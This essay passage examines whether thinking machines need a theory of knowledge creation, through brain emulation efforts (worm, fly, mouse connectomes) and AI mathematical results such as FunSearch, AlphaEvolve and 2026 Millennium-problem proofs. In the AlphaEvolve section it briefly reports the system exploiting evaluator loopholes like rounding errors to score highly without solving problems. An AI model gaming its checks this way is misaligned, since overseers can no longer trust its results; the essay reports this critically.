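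The experiment also applies better to some kinds of neuroscience than to others. Jonas and Kording mostly collected data and looked for patterns in it. They say they could have tested the right idea about the chip's structure fairly easily if they had had a way to come up with it. The researchers who explained the dopamine recordings could come up with the right idea because they already knew the algorithm, and the studies of replay began with a definite idea about how the brain might combine blocks or instructions. Scans of people thinking of uses for a brick are closer to what Jonas and Kording did, so they are more likely to produce misleading results like the Donkey Kong transistor.

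The wiring diagram did prove very useful for building a working copy of the chip, because the diagram's makers knew what a single transistor does. The copy ran the games perfectly, even though the methods of neuroscience could not explain how.

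## Copying a brain without understanding it

The enthusiasts who copied the 6502 chip didn't need to know how it ran Donkey Kong. Whole brain emulation would apply the same approach to a person, by mapping a brain in detail and running the result as a program. If the copy thought of new explanations, it would be a thinking machine. It would also be the clearest counterexample to the necessity claim, because its builders would have had no theory of how knowledge is created, either in the brain or in general.

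Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes whole brain emulation as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". But copying a brain still requires some understanding of it. When Sandberg modelled how soon emulation might arrive, he listed four requirements: computing power, money, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a program that runs.

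In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A program that only behaves like a person wouldn't count. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out.

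### How much theory does copying need?

The first step is to preserve the brain with chemicals, which stops all its activity. This is acceptable only if the brain's structure holds what matters. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, though nobody has independently replicated the result. Choosing a preservation method requires knowing which structures hold memories and skills, but not how people think with them.

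Technicians then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10<sup>21</sup> bytes of images, but the wiring information in them would come to only a few petabytes, hundreds of thousands of times less. To reduce the images to wiring, someone has to know which details can safely be discarded. Electron microscopes also show very little of a brain's chemistry. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light can show fine detail. It can also label particular molecules, but its users must first decide which ones.

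Tracing requires the least theory. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. They need to recognise cell edges and synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

A connectome doesn't show what a signal does when it arrives. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of the missing details, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. These can matter as much as the wiring. Many models use "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, whose voltage rises when signals arrive and leaks away in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage drops back to zero.

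Suppose neuron A has 10 synapses onto neuron B. B fires when its voltage reaches 7 units, and it loses a fifth of its voltage between signals. If each synapse adds 0.3 units, every signal from A adds 3. B's voltage is 3 after the first signal, 5.4 after the second and 7.32 after the third, so B fires at the third signal. If each synapse adds only 0.1 units, B's voltage approaches 5 and B never fires, even though the wiring is the same.

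To run the program, the builders also need rules for how synapses change with experience. Some simulations leave these out, but a thinking machine needs them because it has to remember a new idea long enough to criticise it. Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simple neurons would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which a single top graphics chip can perform. It would also need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times more than such a chip has.

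Finally, somebody has to check the copy by comparing its activity with recordings that the builders didn't use, and its behaviour with the original's. Deutsch doubts that anyone can recognise a half-built mind, but copiers can at least compare each part of their work with a real brain. They have no agreed standard for this comparison yet, and nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to see each cell fire.

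This is a lot of theory, but nearly all of it is about cells. In Marr's terms, the copiers have to understand the hardware very well. If they can measure everything they need, they could copy a brain without knowing what steps a person goes through to have an idea, or why those steps work.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Biologists have had a connectome, or wiring diagram of the nervous system, for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but John White and colleagues took 15 years over the project, tracing neurons by hand on printed images and combining slices from five worms. Other researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Nobody has yet copied the worm from these diagrams, so a wiring diagram is probably not enough.

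Contributors to the open project OpenWorm have been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. Their simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or follow a chemical trail. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but get none back. Researchers had measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of a cell, so the project had to estimate the rest from other animals. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, does send information from the body back to the brain, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

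Worms are hard to copy despite their small size. Most of their neurons seem to send smoothly varying signals instead of firing. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that spread to other cells. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons in all. The signals often differed from those predicted from the connectome.

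Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He is probably right, but the modellers mostly lack measurements. The best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and few researchers have studied wiring, chemistry and activity in the same worm. Deng wants to collect all three. The long failure to copy the worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence against copying from fuller data, which nobody has tried yet.

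### The fruit fly

In October 2024, a collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders worked on it for six years, using AI tools.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a program using very few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and leakage rate. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which Mineault says they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. So the wiring holds a surprising amount of information, at least about an insect's built-in behaviour. Mineault warns that learning plays a larger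 part in the mammalian cortex.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found the missing numbers another way. They gave an artificial network the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown values until the network detected motion well. Its activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments. But this worked because the researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion, which is knowledge at Marr's top level.

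If people copying a human brain can't measure the properties of a circuit and have to train it instead, they need to know what the circuit does. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where we don't know what most of the circuits do. Nobody could say what task would train the circuits that produce a new scientific explanation. Copying a brain may therefore require some of the theory it was supposed to avoid.

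### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, then eats. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

The technical account in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The program repeats this cycle every 15 milliseconds:

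1. It turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons of Shiu's model.
2. It runs the brain model.
3. It reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over 1,000 of these.
4. It converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom" and passes them to a virtual body, which other researchers had built.

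Software trained to imitate real flies then moves the legs. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They described the visual system's activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the simulated fly did. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short list of rules could replace Eon's whole brain model and the video would look much the same: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. Eon's program also leaves out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn the brain's commands into steps in a real fly.

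Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues made a similar point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained another network, by trial and error, to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains, said that a random network might do just as well in Eon's system (The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, one of the company's advisers, said he had urged Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence (Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*).

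The critics are right that the video isn't evidence of an emulation. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly behaved any worse. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, asks researchers to agree on what counts as success.

A fairer test may soon be possible. In 2026, researchers released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026). It includes the nerve cord, so a model could move the legs through the fly's own circuits. Programmers soon used it to play Doom (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*) and Beat Saber, a rhythm game. Mineault found that most of these demonstrations didn't run the full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber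 player had learned only one track and hardly used its visual input.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published something close to that for a piece of mouse visual cortex. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and mapped the tissue. It contained about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons, and the whole volume is about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain.

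With both kinds of data from the same animal, researchers can look for rules that connect what a neuron does with how it is wired. They have found, for example, that neurons that respond to similar features of a scene tend to connect to one another. Copying a brain will require many more such rules. Today's methods can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult. They suggest learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying the results to larger brains. A trained network might learn this relationship without anyone being able to state it, in which case even this step would need less theory than it appears to.

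The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. Imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, according to a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate reported in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The estimate adds $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing, or $100 to $300 a neuron. Better software has since cut the cost of correcting cubic-millimetre samples to roughly that of imaging them.

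Mapping has become much cheaper overall. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 a neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030. Using the neuron counts in *Research Report* (2025), a whole map would then cost:

| | Neurons | At $100 a neuron | At $1 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
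| Worm | 300 | $30,000 | $300 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

These totals are probably too low for mice and people, whose neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, and they exclude the cost of measuring what the neurons do. Researchers also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

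The McGovern Institute reports that a complete map of a mouse brain is another 10 to 15 years away, so Eon would have to guess most of the wiring to meet its two-year plan for a mouse. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, faithful copies are increasingly plausible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars, according to a summary of the report's key findings. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring all these dates forward.

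### What neuroscientists think structure can reveal

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists whether the structure of a preserved brain would hold its owner's memories. Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strengths, not of finer molecular details. Fewer, 45.6 per cent, thought it would be possible in principle to read a particular memory, such as the route through a maze, from a perfect snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

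The survey also asked about a real technique that fixes a brain with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. The median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that, if the technique worked perfectly, the brain would still hold enough information to decode some memories. Respondents were split, however, with answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median estimate of the chance that such a brain could yield an emulation with the animal's memories was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if scientists had also made recordings from that animal's brain cells.

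The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a worm brain by about 2045, a mouse brain by 2065 and a human brain by 2125. These dates are much later than those many AI researchers give for AGI, so if both groups are right, emulation won't settle the necessity claim.

The answers may not represent neuroscientists in general, because only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of a larger group from a computational neuroscience conference replied. The specialists were less confident than the conference group about decoding memories, with a median of 30 per cent compared with 50 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. Carboncopies helps to promote a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain, which was still unclaimed in December 2025.

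But a thinking machine doesn't need anybody's memories. An emulation that remembered nothing from the life of the person it was copied from, but could still learn as a child does, might eventually come up with its own explanations. Its builders would have to get the brain's general design and learning rules right, but errors in individual synapses might matter much less. Someone could therefore doubt that memories will ever be readable and still expect emulation to produce a thinking machine.

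### What a working copy would settle

If an emulation of a human brain worked, people would have built a thinking machine without first understanding how thought creates knowledge. We would learn much less from a failed emulation, because the cause could be the lack of a theory of thought or a copying error, such as leaving out a molecule that matters or getting the strengths of the synapses wrong.

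A machine made by copying a brain would exist before the theory of how thought creates knowledge, as would a mind that somebody had evolved. A defender of the necessity claim could say that the copy doesn't count because its builders only transcribed what evolution had already made. That may be a fair description of their work, but it doesn't change the order in which the machine and the theory would arrive.

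A working copy would make the mechanism of thought easier to study. Researchers could record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living human brain. They could reset the copy to the moment before it had an idea, change one connection and run the same few seconds again. They could gradually simplify the neurons to find out which details the copy needs in order to have ideas. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect experiments like these to show which features of the brain matter for memory.

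But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, as the simulated chip and today's language models show. With an emulation, researchers could test a theory of creativity very quickly, but they would still have to think of the theory.

Researchers would also face ethical limits. On Deutsch's view, an emulation that thinks is a person, so disabling parts of it until it stops having ideas would be experimenting on a person. They could start with an emulated mouse, but if Deutsch is right about animals, a mouse doesn't have the ability they would be looking for.

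## What machines have discovered so far

Companies have built AI systems without a theory of how thought creates knowledge, and some of these systems have produced results that nobody knew before. How far this weakens the claim that we need such a theory before we can build a thinking machine depends on whether those results include explanations. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where software can check many of the answers.

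### How FunSearch found a larger cap set

In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. There are 81 cards, and you can lay out at most 20 without including a set. Mathematicians call a set-free collection a cap set and ask how large one can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, far too many to check every collection. The largest known cap set for eight features had 496 cards until December 2023, when Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one with 512.

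Their system, FunSearch, looks for a program that builds a large cap set:

1. People write a simple program that takes cards in order of priority and skips any card that would complete a set. They leave one part open for improvement, the function that gives each card its priority.
2. They also write an evaluator, which runs the program and counts the cards it collects.
3. FunSearch picks a few earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model.
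4. The model writes a new version.
5. The evaluator runs it. FunSearch discards versions that crash or take too long and stores the others with their scores.
6. The cycle starts again from step 3, and can go round about a million times.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid producing endless small variations on one idea. It periodically deletes the worst half of the populations and restarts them with programs from the better ones.

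The finished programs are short enough to read. One that FunSearch wrote for a related problem treated the features in groups of three. The researchers had to spot this pattern themselves, but it revealed a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry and got a better result.

### How AlphaEvolve extended the loop

In May 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses a similar loop on much larger programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then puts some of the best programs so far and their scores into a prompt. A fast language model generates many edits, and a slower, more capable model generates fewer edits that are often better. The evaluator can start with easy tests, to reject bad programs before running harder ones. The best programs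 go into later prompts, along with some weaker ones that work differently. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of generated edits, while FunSearch needed millions of generated programs.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works even if the grids contain complex numbers. The researchers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Google used another program that AlphaEvolve produced to schedule jobs in its data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average.

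These discoveries are new facts and methods. The 48-multiplication method shows how to get the answer, but not why 48 multiplications are enough when the best known method had needed 49 for half a century.

### Is the loop conjecture and criticism?

The search includes both parts of Popper's account, conjecture and refutation. The language model generates guesses, most of them bad, and the evaluator eliminates the ones that fail. The 512-card cap set came from this process and was not deduced from data.

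But people choose the problem and write the evaluator before the loop starts, and the loop can't change either. This is Deutsch's objection to fixed objectives, and it causes trouble in practice. In late 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the evaluator, such as rounding errors, to get high scores without solving the problem. AlphaEvolve criticised only the programs, so the researchers had to notice the loopholes and write a better evaluator.

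I don't think it matters much that people supplied the problem. Andrew Wiles didn't invent Fermat's Last Theorem or the standard of proof he worked to, and nobody denies that he created new knowledge. So the loop seems to be a narrow kind of conjecture and criticism that works wherever someone can write down in advance what counts as better, which nobody has done for explanations.

### Erdős problems

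The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which have become a popular test for AI. When an AI produces a solution, it is easy to mistake old knowledge for new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, objected that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

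Seven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a real solution, this time to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Announcements don't show how often AI fails. In a more systematic test by Epoch AI, AI solved two of 68 open Erdős problems, about 3 per cent, under a fixed budget. Those two solutions are still new knowledge, and the test doesn't show what AI could solve with a much larger budget.

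### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI did spend much more in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

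On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work went like this:

1. On 1 September the staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another.
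2. The staff asked some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and other groups to prove the opposite.
3. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a breakdown in the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out viscosity.
4. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
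5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI didn't publish the cost. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put it at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's prices, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate of $22 million.

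This is much closer to research than AlphaEvolve's loop. No evaluator could score a half-finished proof, so the agents had to judge which approaches were promising. But the staff made several important decisions, including which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

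The proof also lets a smooth outside force push the fluid. The official problem allows this, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that when most people refer to the problem, they mean the version without a force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no force. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

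### Whose idea was it?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working towards the September result too. In mid-August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and they posted the proof the day before OpenAI's announcement. They relied heavily on language models, including Claude and OpenAI's products. But the basic approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years.

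OpenAI later realised that the rumour it had heard was about this pair. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes the company, or perhaps its agents, knew far more about the pair's approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up their data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

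The mathematics doesn't settle whether there was a leak. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof used a completely different one. The agents could have learned the general approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for leaving no time to write the proof up properly or credit earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

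If the agents did use a hint, they contributed less than OpenAI suggests. They would still have had to close the gap between forced Euler and Navier–Stokes, which no person had done. Mathematicians build on one another's approaches all the time, so a proof that uses a borrowed idea can still be new knowledge. But it would be weaker evidence that a machine can come up with the idea itself.

### What a Lean check covers

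Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the announcement, and that the code matches the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the written argument can go astray, starting with an exercise that a school pupil could follow. The claim is that

*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

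is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. You can see the mistake by putting in *x* = 0, because the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. When they asked for a translation into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but the proof they had submitted was still wrong.

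Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written version bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. They say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't say it is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatches matter because people looking for an explanation would naturally turn to the 166-page manuscript, which Lean hasn't checked.

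A machine can also prove the wrong theorem. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Proving existence is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists reviewed the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish what OpenAI had announced. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

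### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, much less than the work on Navier–Stokes.

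OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because one, which the other two depended on, contained a sign error, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would give a much better idea of what the model can do.

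Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and thought only seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof (Infobae). The quality of the writing was uneven. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) couldn't follow the solution to one of his favourite problems, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

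Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specialised or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this (Infobae). If the mathematicians are right, that would partly answer the complaint that people always supply the problem, but we would still need to know how the model chose its questions.

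### Where outside review stands

By the end of November 2026, reviewers had got much further with some results than with others.

The most thoroughly checked discovery is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules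 require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before late 2028.

Gómez-Serrano told NPR in September that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. The written proof has not yet had a proper review. The Yang–Mills committee accepted the existence proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, which they hadn't yet assessed.

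Checking of the October manuscripts is further behind. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, and nobody had finished checking it by late November. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the proof had removed some technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru's *FT* (2026)).

Some of these systems have produced new proofs, which shows that a machine can find an important proof before we understand how mathematicians find them.

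### Is a proof that nobody understands new knowledge?

The Navier–Stokes proof disappointed many mathematicians. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that for now it "doesn't teach us much", though serious rewriting might change that. Mathematicians had wanted a breakdown partly because the tools for finding one might help with turbulence and other difficult flows, so learning only that one exists is less useful.

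The Riemann proof drew the same complaint. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so Maynard and others mainly wanted to know why it was true. Alpöge admitted he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026)).

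The reply is that a correct proof is new knowledge regardless of who understands it. Until September, nobody could say whether the forced equations break down. Other mathematicians can build on a theorem without understanding its proof, as Kim did with the Hodge result.

Popper would have taken this side of the argument. In a 1967 lecture he imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms which nobody reads for years, and he said the books still contain objective knowledge. He added that somebody must be able, in principle, to understand a book. A 166-page proof probably passes that test. It is harder to say whether 17 million lines of code do. Alpöge himself says they are "full of garbage", though he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary.

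But the reply shows only that there is a new proof, not a new explanation. A table of logarithms contains a lot of knowledge but explains nothing. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, so mathematicians can now begin to study it.

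The proofs may contain explanations that nobody has extracted yet. OpenAI's announcement gives a rough account of how the fluid breaks down. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks, while enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that only a smooth outside force is left. This is an explanation in outline, which is more than AlphaEvolve offered for its 48 multiplications. People can't yet follow how the cancellation works or tell which parts of the construction are essential.

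Mathematicians are trying to fill in these gaps. Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein (2026) had a 265-page draft of *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still assumes thirteen steps without proving them. Mathematicians may also have an alternative to study, a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing without AI and that others are still checking (Understanding AI).

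Sometimes a proof is never followed by an explanation. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and half a century later nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand. The new proofs could also remain unexplained. The work on Yang–Mills theory suggests another possibility, that no great idea was missing. OpenAI's model built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s (Mint).

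### Where no software can check the answer

In the natural sciences, people have to judge the answer themselves, and the evidence is much thinner. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. An account of how such a system works would be explanatory knowledge, so the announcement looked like a more direct challenge to Deutsch than any proof.

But The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have started with much of the answer, though it could still have supplied a missing step. Until someone compares what the group told Claude with what Claude added, the case is poor evidence that a machine has come up with a new scientific explanation.

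Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

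Two papers are a very small sample, and the best models have improved since July. The authors might also have judged the agents' work harshly, since they had already answered the questions their own way. Even so, Deutsch would expect the gap between the agents' engineering and their research, because an agent can run its code to check that it works, but no program could check whether these agents had learned anything worth publishing.

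Companies may have concentrated on mathematics because its answers are easy to check, so the lack of clear successes in other fields could partly reflect less effort there. For each case, the table shows who chose the problem, who judged the answer and whether the work produced an explanation.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who judged the answer | Did an explanation result? |
|---|---|---|---|
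| FunSearch, cap sets | Researchers | An evaluator the researchers wrote | In part, when people spotted a symmetry in a related program |
| AlphaEvolve, multiplying grids | Researchers | An evaluator the researchers wrote | No, a method |
| Epoch's 68 Erdős problems | Epoch, from Erdős's list | Epoch | Unclear |
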